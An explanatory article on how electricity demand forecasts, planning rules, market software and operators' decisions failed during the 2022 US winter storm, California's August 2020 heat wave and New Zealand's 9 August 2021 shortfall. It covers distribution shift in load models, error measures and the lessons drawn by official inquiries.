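# How forecasting models and human operators fail together in unprecedented conditions: lessons from extreme-weather grid crises

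## How grid operators forecast demand and decide what to run

An electricity grid stores almost no power, so supply must match what customers are drawing at every moment. Operators treat the batteries and pumped-water reservoirs that do store some as another source of supply. Engineers call customers' demand the load and measure it in megawatts (MW); a large nuclear reactor supplies roughly 1,000 MW. The grid operator, called a "balancing authority" in US documents, keeps supply and load equal in its area. Many power stations need hours or days to start, so the operator has to choose what to run before anyone knows what the load will be.

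Grid operators use demand forecasts to decide which power plants to run. Models fitted to past weather and demand produce the forecasts, and staff check and adjust them. This works well on ordinary days. In several heat waves and cold snaps since 2020, both the models and the staff were wrong, and some operators had to cut power to customers. Public bodies later investigated why.

### Why supply must equal load at every moment

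The generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, which is 60 cycles per second (hertz, Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Britain. When load exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the spinning generators, which slow down, and the frequency falls. Britain's operator must keep the frequency within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz and aims to keep it within 0.2 Hz, according to NESO's *What is frequency?* The Eastern Interconnection, the synchronised grid that covers the eastern two-thirds of the United States and much of Canada, has a narrower normal band of 59.95 to 60.05 Hz. Automatic controls and control-room staff work together to keep the frequency within such limits (US Department of Energy, 2018).

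When frequency falls far enough, power stations trip offline, which removes more supply and can make frequency fall further. The Arizona utility TEP warns its customers that more outages may follow. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) reports that the Texas grid came within four minutes of a potential complete blackout in February 2021, during Winter Storm Uri. (FERC is the US federal energy regulator; NERC is the organisation that writes reliability rules for the North American grid.) Operators saved the grid by load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to stop the whole system from collapsing. They shed 20,000 MW, and more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. Estimates of the deaths range from over 200 to over 800. Load shedding is less harmful than a complete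 blackout, but the harm is still serious, and most of what operators do in the preceding days is meant to keep it from becoming necessary.

### From the weather forecast to the emergency alert

Grid operators start with a weather forecast, mainly of temperature. A load model uses the forecast temperatures, the hour and the day of the week to predict electricity demand, or load. Operators make their first forecast several days ahead and revise it as the day approaches. The most important version is the day-ahead forecast, which predicts the next day's load hour by hour. Many operators aim to keep its error near or below 3%.

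Staff then review the model's output and may change it using their own judgment, a step called operator adjustment. Before the December 2022 storm, some staff altered the output by hand to make it more realistic, while others added a margin, called an "adder", to allow for forecast error. Forecasters at PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, adjusted their model's output, but their demand forecast was still too low.

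Operators use the adjusted forecast for unit commitment, the decision about which power plants to switch on. The timing of this decision matters as much as the forecast's accuracy. Slow-starting plants must be told to start before the ordinary day-ahead schedule comes out, or they cannot run. Gas-fired plants also have to buy fuel, and little gas is traded over weekends and holidays. In December 2022, many gas plants had not arranged fuel for the hours when operators wanted them, and by the time they were called on, there was no gas to buy. An operator who learns in the morning that the previous day's forecast was too low therefore cannot count on starting the plants that a better forecast would have called for. For this reason, some operators, including SPP on the central plains, commit certain plants several days before a storm.

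On top of the expected load, the operator keeps an operating reserve, which is capacity held ready to cover both forecast errors and breakdowns. Each megawatt of underestimated load therefore leaves one less to cover forced outages, the unplanned loss of all or part of a plant's output. Extreme cold causes forecast errors and breakdowns at the same time. FERC and NERC found that mechanical and electrical failures became more frequent as temperatures fell, and at the worst point of the 2022 storm 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly out at once. They also concluded that accurate load forecasts alone could not have made up for losses on that scale. Forecast error was one cause of those blackouts, but probably not the largest.

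When reserves run low, the operator buys power from neighbours if they have any to sell. The next step is an energy emergency alert, which has three levels in North America. At level 1, every available generator is committed and the operator is worried about its reserves. At level 2, it is reducing load by measures milder than load shedding, such as calling on customers who have agreed to cut their use when asked. At level 3, load shedding is imminent or under way.

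### Tomorrow's load and next winter's worst case

A day-ahead forecast estimates how much power customers will draw at a given time the next day, such as 7 a.m. Months earlier, operators and their regulators use a seasonal assessment to judge whether existing plants could carry the highest load of the coming season. The assessment usually considers two peaks. The 50/50 forecast is a peak with an even chance of being exceeded and represents a normal winter or summer. The 90/10 forecast has a 10% chance of being exceeded and represents an extreme one. Planners subtract expected outages from available capacity and compare the remainder with each peak.

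The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, went through these steps before the winter of 2022–23. It deducted 577 MW of planned outages and 2,800 MW of unplanned ones, which left 33,079 MW available. That was 2,784 MW more than the 50/50 peak of 30,295 MW, but 1,284 MW less than the 90/10 peak of 34,363 MW. TVA could cover that deficit with about 1,626 MW of load management. This would leave about 340 MW to spare in a one-in-ten winter, provided that unplanned outages did not exceed 2,800 MW.

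The label "90/10" describes only load. Outages are a separate assumption. LG&E/KU, a pair of Kentucky utilities that run one grid area, assumed that 3.66% of coal capacity and 6.36% of gas capacity would be out. If the same cold raises load and breaks plants, then combining a 90/10 load with a typical outage rate is a milder test than the label suggests. Counting on imports, as several operators did, also makes the test milder, because imports are least available when neighbouring areas are freezing too.

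NERC assembles such assessments continent-wide from projections that each area supplies. NERC's *2025–2026 Winter Reliability Assessment* (2025) rated every area adequate for a normal peak and listed several that could run short in more extreme conditions. Walton (2026), in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*, reports that the November 2026 edition again lists parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England as at risk of shortfalls. PJM (2026) forecasts that demand in its area will reach a winter record of about 147,500 MW this season under expected conditions, against 182,426 MW of operational capacity.

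Operators can check a day-ahead forecast against the actual load within a day, but a 90/10 peak forecast may go untested for years.

### A simple load model and how it fails

Behind most load forecasts stands some form of regression, a formula fitted to past data that gives the expected load for stated conditions. TVA used 24 of them, one for each hour of the day, fitted to the previous three years. The inputs were calendar factors such as month, weekday and holidays, the temperature in the region's five largest cities, and a weighted average of the last 72 hours' temperature, because buildings take time to cool. With everything but temperature stripped away, a winter model is a straight line:

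forecast load = a − b × temperature

where b is the extra load for each degree of cold.

In an invented example, a grid operator has three winters of data, all from days between 20 and 50°F, and a line with a = 50,000 MW and b = 600 MW per degree fits them perfectly. The data don't show that below 20°F, backup electric heaters switch on in homes with heat pumps, and the true slope becomes 900 MW per degree.

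| Temperature (invented example) | Forecast load | Actual load | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50°F | 20,000 MW | 20,000 MW | 0 |
| 20°F | 38,000 MW | 38,000 MW | 0 |
| 10°F | 44,000 MW | 47,000 MW | 3,000 MW (6.4%) |
| 5°F | 47,000 MW | 51,500 MW | 4,500 MW (8.7%) |

Forecast error is actual load minus forecast load, as a percentage of actual load, so it is positive when the model underestimates demand. The gap between actual and forecast load grows by 300 MW for every degree below 20°F. At 5°F, the operator is short by 4,500 MW, the output of four or five large reactors. Past accuracy would not reveal this gap, because the model fit perfectly wherever there was data to check it.

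A heat pump draws heat from the outside air and delivers less of it as the air gets colder, until an electric resistance heater has to help. FERC and NERC estimate that homes with this equipment use up to four times as much electricity per hour at −10°F as at 32°F.

A load forecast can also miss because the weather forecast was wrong. Operators can separate this error from the load model's own error by rerunning the model with the actual temperature, which engineers call a backcast. Suppose the weather service predicted 10°F and the operator planned for 44,000 MW, but the temperature was 5°F and demand reached 51,500 MW, a miss of 7,500 MW. If the backcast gives 47,000 MW, then 3,000 MW of the miss came from the weather forecast and 4,500 MW from the load model. Operators who ran backcasts after the December 2022 storm found that their load forecasts were still off with the temperatures corrected,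 so weather forecast errors alone did not explain the misses.

To score a whole run of forecasts, operators use the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For n forecasts F and the corresponding actual loads A,

MAPE = (100 ÷ n) × the sum of |A − F| ÷ A

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) expresses each forecast error as a percentage of actual load, ignores whether the forecast was too high or too low, and averages the results. Averaging can hide a rare bad day because if one day has the 8.7% error from the example and nine others have 2% errors, the MAPE is 2.7%, which still meets a 3% target. MAPE also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although an overestimate wastes fuel and an underestimate can leave people without heat. For 23 and 24 December 2022, the eight hardest-hit operators had an average MAPE of 9.88%, about three times the usual target, but that figure does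 not show that only eight of the 64 forecasts behind it were too high.

### Distribution shift

The hypothetical operator's problem is an example of distribution shift, which means the conditions in which people use a model differ from those it was fitted to. The term covers several situations, and a defence against one may be useless against another.

Sometimes the distribution of the inputs, p(x), changes while the distribution of load given those inputs, p(y | x), stays the same. The heaters in the example would always have come on below 20°F, but it had never been that cold. An input like the 5°F morning is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those in the data. During the 2022 storm, one operator faced cold three standard deviations beyond its normal December lows and had no load data for such temperatures. Staff can in principle spot this in advance because the unusual input appears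 in the weather forecast, and statisticians have developed formal methods to warn of such inputs.

In other cases the inputs look ordinary, but their relation to demand has changed. If a few hundred thousand households replace gas furnaces with heat pumps, a 25°F morning draws more power than the same morning did three years earlier, so p(y | x) is different. Checking the temperature won't reveal the shift, which appears only in the actual loads. Such changes are under way in much of North America. According to NERC, data centres that run around the clock are lengthening the hours of peak demand in Texas, and electric heating is raising winter peaks in the Southeast. Skinner reports in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* that NERC expects demand to rise this winter in 21 of its 23 regions.

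A model can also fail when familiar inputs occur in an unfamiliar combination. Suppose the invented model also subtracts 2,000 MW on public holidays because offices close, and every holiday in its data was mild. This could easily happen, since the usual three years of data include only three Christmases. If Christmas Day is then 20°F, checking each input separately finds nothing odd, because the data contain plenty of 20°F mornings and several Christmases. But heating in occupied homes may offset the drop in office demand, and the model still subtracts 2,000 MW. Something similar happened in December 2022, when most operators expected the holiday weekend to lower load, but in the extreme cold it did not.

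A longer history includes more severe cold, but it swaps one kind of shift for another, because data from 1985 describe a grid with different houses, heaters and industries. For its seasonal forecasts, TVA estimated the response of load to temperature from the last three years, then applied that response to every hour of temperature since 1960. This gave a wide range of possible peaks for the grid at its present size. The method sensibly widens the sample of weather, but it adds no evidence about how people use power in severe cold beyond what the three years contain. For the coldest hours since 1960, it has to extend the fitted response past its data, much like the straight line at 5°F. A 90/10 peak built this way can therefore inherit the error of the short-term model it is supposed to back up.

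### Official inquiries and their limits

Most of what outsiders know about control rooms in these conditions comes from official inquiries, which investigate the causes of a failure and recommend changes. FERC and NERC announced a joint inquiry into the December 2022 storm within days. A team of more than 50 specialists from FERC, NERC, NERC's regional organisations and the US weather agency published its findings in October 2023, in a staff report that does not formally represent FERC's views. State regulators also hold inquiries. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023), for example, sought to determine the root causes of what went wrong at LG&E/KU. Operators also review their own performance, as PJM, TVA and SPP did after this storm.

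Such teams can see forecasts at each lead time alongside actual loads, the times of alerts, frequency readings, and outage records obtained directly from plant owners. The law determines what data they can demand. Gas producers and processors are outside FERC's jurisdiction and did not provide everything the team requested, so the account of the fuel supply is less complete than that of the electric system. Some plant owners sent data that the team could not analyse.

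Some reviews are more independent than others. An operator reviewing its own performance has an obvious interest in the verdict, and the public inquiry cites several such reviews as evidence. FERC and NERC also have a stake, since NERC writes the reliability rules and FERC approves them. Their team was therefore judging its own organizations' rules when it considered proposing more mandatory cold-weather standards for power plants. It decided instead to press for full use of the standards already approved or in preparation, which may well have been the right decision.

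Hindsight is harder to correct for, especially when judging individual lessons. The inquiry team wrote that "these scenarios should no longer be unexpected," which is fair after five cold-weather emergencies in eleven years, four of them with loads above some operators' forecasts. The team also notes that the two operators that used an adder, LG&E/KU and Santee Cooper in South Carolina, had the lowest errors for 24 December. But nearly every operator's forecast was too low in that storm, so any operator that habitually added something would have looked accurate. Testing whether adders improve forecasts would take a whole winter's data, including the mild days on which they make the forecast worse.

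## California, August 2020: planning targets based on ordinary heat

On the evenings of 14 and 15 August 2020, California's grid operator ordered rotating outages for the first time since 2001. In a rotating outage, utilities briefly cut off one group of customers after another. The operator's day-ahead forecasts of the two peaks were within about 2% of the actual load, which met the usual target. The larger errors were in how much capacity planners had required for August and in the market that arranged supply a day ahead.

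CAISO, the operator serving about 80% of California's load, investigated the outages at the governor's request with the CPUC, the regulator that sets capacity requirements for most of the state's electricity retailers, and the CEC, the agency that forecasts demand. Their *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020) attributes the outages to a combination of extreme heat, planning targets that neglected the early evening, and faults in the day-ahead market. The final version of January 2021 left these findings mostly unchanged, according to Holden (2021), a member of the state assembly. All three bodies were judging their own work, and they accepted shared responsibility. The Department of Market Monitoring, which is independent but housed within CAISO, provides a partial check. Its *Report on system and market conditions, issues and performance* (2020) agrees with many of their conclusions but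 differs on some points of emphasis.

### A 1-in-2 forecast plus 15%

California's electricity retailers must contract for capacity in advance. For August 2020, their target was 51,413 MW, based on a 1-in-2 (or 50/50) peak forecast of 44,740 MW plus a margin of about 15%. Six percentage points of the margin were for operating reserve, and the other nine had to cover breakdowns and any load above the forecast. The CPUC had settled on 15% in 2004 and had not revised it. Recent peaks gave it little reason to, since the yearly peak had stayed below the 1-in-2 forecast in four of the previous five years.

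A heat wave covered the whole western United States in mid-August. The CEC rated it a 1-in-35-year event, and the six days from 14 August included four of California's five hottest August days since 1985. Three days in July 2006 had been hotter, however. Load was less unusual than the weather. It reached 46,802 MW on 14 August, below the 1-in-5 peak of 47,755 MW in CAISO's *2020 Summer Loads and Resources Assessment* (2020), published before the outages.

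The table compares the margin with what CAISO needed at each day's peak. The figures are percentages of the 44,740 MW forecast, and rounding affects some totals.

| | Planning margin | 14 August, 4:56 p.m. | 15 August, 5:37 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating reserve | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Load above forecast, before demand reductions | 9.0 for this and forced outages | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| Forced outages | (in the 9.0 above) | 4.8 | 4.4 |
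| Planned outages that nobody had replaced | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 15.0 | 17.5 | 14.3 |

On 14 August the need exceeded the margin by 2.5 points, or about 1,100 MW. Neither the extra load nor the breakdowns alone would have used up nine points, but together they used 10.1. Heat contributed to both, since gas plants produce less in hot air. On 15 August the need stayed within the margin, but CAISO still had to cut power.

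Imports also fell short, and heat in neighbouring regions was only part of the reason. CAISO normally imports 6,000 to 7,000 MW, net of exports, on high-load days. Importers offered 40 to 50% more power for 14 and 15 August than retailers had under contract. But a damaged transmission line in the Pacific Northwest had reduced what the grid could carry into California by about 650 MW, so some of the offered power could not get in. The day-ahead market had also accepted a great many exports, which reduce net imports.

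### The hours after the peak

Planners had based the rule on the hour of highest load, reasoning that a system with enough capacity then would have enough at any other time. This was true while most plants could run around the clock. The reasoning fails when solar makes up a large share of supply, because the riskiest hour is then the peak of net load, which is load minus wind and solar output.

On 14 August, load reached its official peak at 4:56 p.m., but net load, the demand left for other plants after wind and solar, peaked at 6:51 p.m. at 42,237 MW. Between those times, wind and solar output fell by about 5,400 MW. Load fell by less because the evening stayed hot and air conditioners kept running.

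The planning rule gave each solar or wind farm a single value for the month, typically about a fifth of its maximum output. For solar, this was too low in the afternoon and too high after sunset. CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring found that wind and solar farms counted for 4,300 MW of the August target but produced about 2,490 MW less between 6 and 8 p.m. on the two days. Customers who had agreed to cut their use when asked counted for another 1,847 MW, and over a third of that was unavailable when the outages began.

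Sioshansi (2021), in *California's Outages Blamed On Warming Climate*, argued that the evening loss of solar power, more than the heat, caught CAISO unprepared. The figures for 15 August support him to a degree, since that day's peak was within the plan and the trouble came an hour later. But the heat also meant that more air conditioners were running at sunset, so the two causes are hard to separate. This fits the earlier description of distribution shift as familiar inputs in an unfamiliar combination, because California had been through worse heat in 2006, but not with so much solar power on the grid.

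### How the day-ahead market hid the shortage

Each day CAISO runs a market that matches the next day's supply and demand hour by hour. Retailers enter the load they want to serve, generators and importers offer power, and exporters ask to buy some for customers elsewhere. No rule required retailers to enter all the load they expected. For the peak hour of 14 August they entered 43,416 MW, while CAISO forecast 45,977 MW and the actual load was 46,802 MW. Because the retailers' entries were 3,386 MW below the actual load, the market appeared to have spare power and accepted exports that it might otherwise have refused.

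Traders' virtual bids made this worse. In these purely financial bids, a trader sells power in the day-ahead market without needing to own a power plant, then buys it back at the next day's real-time price. They normally help bring the two prices together. On these days, virtual sales exceeded virtual purchases, so the market counted supply that did not exist and accepted still more exports.

CAISO had a safeguard against this. After the market closes, the residual unit commitment process removes the virtual bids, replaces the retailers' figures with CAISO's own load forecast, and checks whether real plants can meet the resulting demand. If they can't, it is supposed to cut the lowest-priority exports. The process makes two calculations, one for schedules and one for prices. The scheduling calculation follows the order of priority, so it cuts exports before it lets demand exceed supply. On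 these days, the pricing calculation kept the exports and let demand exceed supply in its results. In a hypothetical case with 46,000 MW of supply, 45,500 MW of forecast load and 3,000 MW of accepted exports, the scheduling calculation would cut 2,500 MW of exports and the pricing calculation would cut none.

A software change in 2014 had made CAISO's systems take their final schedules from the pricing calculation. This kept schedules and prices consistent, which other parts of the market needed but the safety check did not. Nobody had noticed the problem, probably because the two calculations differ in this way only when supply is too short to meet demand, which was rare.

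The exports then entered the next day's real-time market as firm commitments. Slides from CAISO (2020) show that the real-time software ranked serving them above avoiding power cuts in California. According to CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring, CAISO curtailed only about 90 MW of exports on 14 August and 30 MW on 15 August, leaving thousands of megawatts of exports to serve on top of the state's own load. It ordered power cuts of 1,000 MW and 500 MW on those days.

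Stopping the exports would not necessarily have prevented the outages. About 2,900 MW of the exports went to neighbours in the Southwest. During the outages, a real-time market shared by western operators sent an average of 1,346 MW into California on the first evening and 530 MW on the second, mostly from the same neighbours. CAISO, CPUC and CEC add that cutting exports at short notice could have put those areas into an emergency, deprived California of their help, and blocked some imports that can flow only because power is moving the other way. Refusing the exports a day earlier would have done less harm, because the neighbours could have made other plans, but the software fault prevented this.

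The monitor also disagreed about how much blame the retailers deserved. They had scheduled about 97% of forecast load for the late afternoon and evening of 14 August and 94% for 15 August, and the monitor considered these shares relatively high. Still, between 6 and 7 p.m. on 14 August the unscheduled 3% was 1,527 MW, more than the load CAISO cut at the time. Some retailers may have had poor data. UCAN, a consumer group, argued in testimony that the big utilities were slow to share smart-meter readings with smaller retailers, which needed them for their forecasts.

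### What the operators saw

CAISO's staff anticipated the shortage and the hours when it would occur. On 12 August they asked plant owners to put off maintenance. By 3 p.m. on 13 August they had issued an alert that reserves might run short between 5 and 9 p.m. the next day. They also asked the public to save power, partly through a dedicated Twitter account with 8,000 followers. Holden complained that the outages still came with "little to no public warning."

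On 14 August a gas plant producing 475 MW broke down at 2:57 p.m. CAISO staff asked neighbours for help, and around 5 p.m. they ordered about 800 MW of emergency demand reductions. As reserves shrank, they began to count customer load that they could disconnect within ten minutes as part of the operating reserve, first 500 MW and then 1,000 MW. The rules allow this for only part of the reserve. The rest must come from plants already running, which can respond automatically if a nuclear station or a major line fails. At 6:38 p.m. those plants could no longer supply enough reserve, so CAISO declared Stage 3, the top of its emergency scale, and ordered 1,000 MW of controlled outages to avoid risking an uncontrolled blackout across the West.

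About 492,000 customers lost power that evening, for between 15 minutes and two and a half hours. The longest outages were in PG&E's service area. The utility had less than ten minutes' notice, so it used a procedure in which field crews switch circuits by hand. The next evening, wind output dropped by 1,200 MW in an hour. Then at 6:13 p.m. a gas plant reduced its output by 248 MW because its scheduling company had sent a mistaken instruction. CAISO ordered another 500 MW of power cuts at 6:28 p.m., and 321,000 customers lost power.

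The staff could not see how much their own market had added to the problem. On 16 August, after two evenings of outages, they worked out the effect of the virtual bids, and they suspended such bidding starting with the market for 18 August. They took longer to find the fault in the safety check, and the correction took effect with the market for 5 September. Exports then fell sharply, and CAISO got through another heat wave that weekend without cutting load.

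17 and 18 August looked worse than either of the first two days. CAISO forecast peaks of 49,825 MW and 50,485 MW, but the actual peaks were 45,152 MW and 47,118 MW. The agencies credit public appeals and emergency measures for most of the difference. This is plausible, but they measured the savings against the forecast, so any overestimate in the forecast counts as conservation.

### The warning before the summer

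CAISO, CPUC and CEC wrote that planners had not anticipated such a heat storm, combined with the pandemic's effects on demand, when they set the targets. Yet CAISO had described much of this risk beforehand. For its summer assessment, it simulated 2,000 versions of the season using weather from 1995 to 2019, and 91% of the tightest hours fell when solar output was low or zero. CAISO warned that the greatest danger was a heat wave extending beyond its own area, which would reduce imports just as solar power faded. On 15 July, 30 days before the outages began, Millar (2020), a CAISO vice-president, repeated this warning to its board in *Briefing on 2020 Summer Loads and Resources Assessment results*.

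The assessment put the chance of reaching Stage 3 during the summer at 1.1% with ordinary imports and 4.7% with lower imports. Even the higher figure amounts to about once in 21 years, and planners commonly accept a shortage once in ten years. Those estimates could reasonably have reassured readers, and one bad summer does not prove them wrong. CAISO had at least studied the kind of event that occurred.

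By July it was also too late to do much. Retailers had contracted for most of their summer capacity the previous autumn, using a forecast adopted in January 2019. When CAISO offered extra payments to uncontracted plants before 14 August, none of the owners accepted, because they had already committed the capacity elsewhere. This is a better defence of the people running the grid that summer than of the 15% margin rule, which was sixteen years old. Since 2019, the market monitor had been questioning whether some of the capacity counted towards that margin would be available when needed.

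### September 2022: higher load, no order for rotating outages

Two years later, a ten-day heat wave put more strain on the grid. Mainzer (2022), CAISO's chief executive, reported a record load of 52,061 MW on 6 September 2022 and, two hours later, a net-load peak of 45,141 MW, about 2,900 MW higher than on 14 August 2020. The western grid also set a record. Cal Advocates (2022), which represents utility customers before the CPUC, wrote that the forecast going into that day made outages look likely. CAISO did not order any. Several municipal utilities in northern California, including Palo Alto's and Alameda's, briefly cut off tens of thousands of customers that day because of a miscommunication with CAISO. Blanke (2022), in *Q3 Report on Market Issues and Performance*, found that no area in the shared western market had cut load to keep the grid reliable.

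The biggest physical change was storage. California had added 3,500 MW of it since mid-2020 (Utility Dive, 2022), and batteries delivered between about 2,600 and 3,400 MW at their evening peaks from 5 to 7 September, as solar output faded. The CPUC had also ordered up to 1,500 MW of additional capacity for 2021 and 2022. CAISO (2022) also credited imports and the market changes made since August 2020.

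Better load forecasting does not explain the result. On the morning of 6 September, CAISO expected a peak of 51,276 MW, according to Energy Central's *How Did CAISO Survive The 6 Sept Heatwave?* That forecast was 785 MW too low, about the same error as on 14 August 2020, even though it was made closer to the peak. At about 5:17 p.m. CAISO declared a level 3 energy emergency alert and told utilities to prepare to cut power to hundreds of thousands of customers. At 5:40 it told the governor that it was one step from rotating outages, and he ordered emergency warnings to the public. Conservation and other efforts lowered demand by about 1,510 MW that day, about 50% more than the 1,000 MW CAISO had ordered utilities to cut on 14 August 2020, so the new capacity may not have been enough without them.

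## New Zealand, August 2021: the emergency tool gave wrong instructions

On the evening of 9 August 2021, one of the coldest of the year, New Zealand's electricity demand reached a record 7,157 MW. Staff at Transpower, the national grid operator, had been warning of a possible shortage since the morning. At 6:47 p.m. they told local distribution companies, which carry power from the grid to homes, to cut demand by 1%. The companies did so in six minutes. At 7:09 p.m. Transpower sent each company an individual limit, calculated with a software tool that it had never used in a national emergency. Many of the limits were wrong. About 34,000 households lost power that night, roughly half of them because of the faulty limits.

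The Electricity Authority, which regulates the industry and contracts Transpower as operator, reviewed the event twice. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) sponsored an investigation for the energy minister, and Transpower hired PBA Consulting to examine its own performance. MBIE had the least stake in the findings, since the Authority was partly judging its own supervision and PBA was reviewing its own client.

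### An accurate load forecast and a shortage of supply

Transpower's first forecast of the day, made before 6 a.m., put the peak at 7,160 to 7,180 MW, at most 0.3% too high. According to MBIE's *Investigation into electricity supply interruptions of 9 August 2021* (2021), the second forecasts that some generating companies buy to check Transpower's were less accurate and showed a lower peak. Transpower then lowered its own expected demand by about 100 MW in its 8 a.m. schedule, which made those who doubted the higher forecast more confident. This may be why the Electricity Authority's *Monitoring, compliance and enforcement* lists inaccurate demand forecasts, along with wind forecasts, among the factors in the emergency.

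Supply was harder to predict. Owners had 602 MW of plant out for planned maintenance, about the same as on that date in 2019. Contact Energy's 385 MW gas plant in Taranaki and a 250 MW Genesis Energy unit at Huntly, both slow to start, were also off. MBIE concluded that either one would have prevented the emergency. But the Huntly unit was cold and needed about nine hours to reach full output. The Electricity Authority's *9 August 2021 demand management event* (2022) found that Genesis could have started it profitably only by deciding to do so between about 10:45 and 11:15 a.m. Even then, it would have reached its minimum output at 6:51 p.m., after the peak.

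Two further losses of generation came close to the peak. At the Tokaanu hydro station, lake weed blocked the water intakes in the morning, cleared during the afternoon and returned just after 6 p.m., cutting output by about 190 MW within an hour. Wind farms had offered nearly 500 MW in mid-afternoon but produced at most about 300 MW during the evening peak. The rules let their owners use a persistence forecast, which assumes that output will stay at its recent level and so overestimates it when the wind is dropping. Both kinds of problem had occurred before. Weed had cut Tokaanu's output by 200 MW during another national grid emergency in 2006.

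### How companies read the warnings

Transpower has three levels of notice, and it used all of them that day.

| Time | Transpower's notice | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6:42 a.m. | Advice: less than 200 MW to spare in the evening | Generators doubted it but postponed some maintenance |
| 1:02 p.m. | Warning: generation and reserves may be insufficient | Some distribution companies paid little attention |
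| 5:10 p.m. | Grid emergency: companies should offer more generation and reduce demand | Load fell by 74 MW by 5:30, but some companies asked whether they had to act at once |
| 6:47 p.m. | Every distribution company must cut its load by 1% | Load fell by 71 MW in six minutes |
| 7:09 p.m. | Individual limits, in MW, for each company | Some companies questioned their limits, and two cut off more customers |

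Three similar advice notices in the previous four weeks had come to nothing. People in the industry told MBIE that Transpower often "cry wolf", and one distribution company said that if Transpower wanted something, it would ring. MBIE hesitantly called this complacency, aware that it was judging with hindsight. The companies' experience justified some doubt about the first notice, but it was a weaker reason for ignoring the second, which was a type Transpower issues less often and mentioned possible cuts in demand.

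The Electricity Authority's *Immediate assurance review of the 9 August 2021 demand management event* (2021) found that the early notices also did not make clear how large a response Transpower needed, or when. Transpower sent the notices by email, but several distribution companies staffed their control rooms and read their email only during business hours. One company had signed up for advice notices without realising that warnings and emergency notices went to a separate list.

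### From a 1% cut to individual limits

By 6:47 p.m. every available generator was running, and Transpower no longer had enough reserve to cover the loss of the largest one. The plant that was correcting small changes in frequency had reached its maximum output. According to PBA's summary, which MBIE reprints, automatic switches might have cut off about 16% of the North Island's load if the frequency had kept falling. MBIE and the Authority both accepted that staff had to reduce demand quickly.

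For the 1% cut, each company could work out its share from its own current load. The individual limits were meant to stop load from rising again and to share the burden fairly. Staff produced them in three steps:

1. They entered the size of the cut, the regions affected and the companies that would take part.
2. The tool divided the load that the grid could supply among those companies, in proportion to their past annual energy use.
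3. Staff sent each company the result as a maximum load in megawatts, to apply until further notice.

The second step was unsuitable for a cold evening. In a hypothetical example, two companies each used 2,000 gigawatt-hours last year. Company A serves farms that pump irrigation water in summer, and is drawing 250 MW tonight. Company B serves homes with electric heating and is drawing 400 MW. A 1% cut leaves 643.5 MW to share. Because their annual use is equal, each gets a limit of about 322 MW. Company A could draw 72 MW more, while company B would have to cut 78 MW, even though the grid needs a total cut of only 6.5 MW.

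Annual energy use makes more sense as a basis in a dry year, when New Zealand's hydro lakes run low and the country has to save power for weeks. PBA found that staff had used the tool as if they faced that kind of shortage. On 9 August the lakes were at about their average level for the time of year, but the country was short of generating capacity for a few hours.

The data were faulty too. Transpower's IT teams had to load new consumption figures by running a script by hand, and nobody had done so since 2017. Staff discovered this earlier in 2021 and wrote a new script, but it contained errors and the update failed, and no one checked whether it had worked.

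A third fault arose on the night, after staff saw that large industrial users were distorting the results of a first run. They took some of these users off the list of companies receiving limits but left their expected demand in the total, so the tool spread those users' share of the cut over everyone else. The Authority noted that the person running the tool could not have seen this.

The limits were far from the companies' actual loads. Northpower was drawing 165 MW, and its limit was 207.7 MW. The Tiwai Point aluminium smelter, the country's largest consumer, could have nearly doubled its usual load. Wellington Electricity had to cut its load from 551 MW to 430 MW, and Unison from 298 MW to 192 MW. Altogether, the limits required further cuts of 236 MW, more than three times the original 71 MW, after total load had already fallen by 3%.

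Transpower later corrected the errors and ran the calculation again. Most limits moved closer to the companies' actual loads, though some hardly changed. A few companies went from having to cut their load to being allowed to increase it, or the reverse. Better data would have helped, most of all at WEL Networks, but probably would not have made the method suitable.

### How the companies found the error

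Transpower's staff learned of the problem from the companies. Northpower queried the national control room at 7:22 p.m., and Wellington Electricity and Unison had done the same by 7:31. Staff told Wellington Electricity and Unison to ignore the large cuts and hold their load steady. By 7:38 p.m., staff had told their managers that something was wrong with the limits the control room had sent 29 minutes earlier.

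Staff did not pass this on to all the other companies. Distribution companies normally called Transpower's regional centres, which forwarded some queries to the national control room and answered others themselves. Five companies questioned their limits and were told to follow them. Two of them, WEL Networks and Electra, cut off more customers as a result. Many companies treated the notice as an order. They knew little about how Transpower calculated the limits, so they had no good way to check them.

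WEL, which serves the area around Hamilton, had responded to the warnings earlier than most. It used ripple control, a signal sent along power lines to switch off household water heaters. Customers rarely notice, because the tanks stay hot for hours. By 6 p.m. WEL had switched off all 20 MW of its water heating. When the 1% order came, companies that had waited still had water heaters to switch off, but WEL had to cut power to 1,372 households. It queried its individual limit too, then complied by cutting off another 16,379 households for between 32 and 72 minutes.

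Around 7:54 p.m. staff tried to use the tool again, this time to plan how to restore power, and had more problems. They gave up on it and at 8:20 p.m. told every company to raise its load by 5%. WEL had cut so much that this increase was not enough to reconnect all of its customers, so some of its households briefly had no power while companies elsewhere were turning water heaters back on.

### Why the household cuts were unnecessary

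MBIE concluded that no household needed to lose power. It estimated that load fell by 217 MW, with 80 MW coming from disconnected households and 137 MW from ripple control. The ripple control reduction was 66 MW more than Transpower had asked for. MBIE added this 66 MW to the 112 MW of water heating that companies never switched off, and concluded that there was 178 MW to spare.

That total is probably too high, because some of the 137 MW was the normal fall in demand after dinner. But MBIE's conclusion doesn't depend on it, since the unused 112 MW alone exceeds the 80 MW taken from households. The estimate relies on information that companies supplied afterwards. On the night, Transpower's staff could only find out by phone how much water heating each company could still switch off.

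MBIE also judged the individual limits unnecessary, since the 1% order had already produced the required cut. It attributed most of the household disconnections to those limits, but they seem to account for about half. Of some 34,000 households disconnected, 16,379 were WEL's and a smaller number were Electra's. The other disconnections followed from the 1% order, which also took no account of which distributors still had water heaters to switch off.

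### Testing and training for a rare emergency

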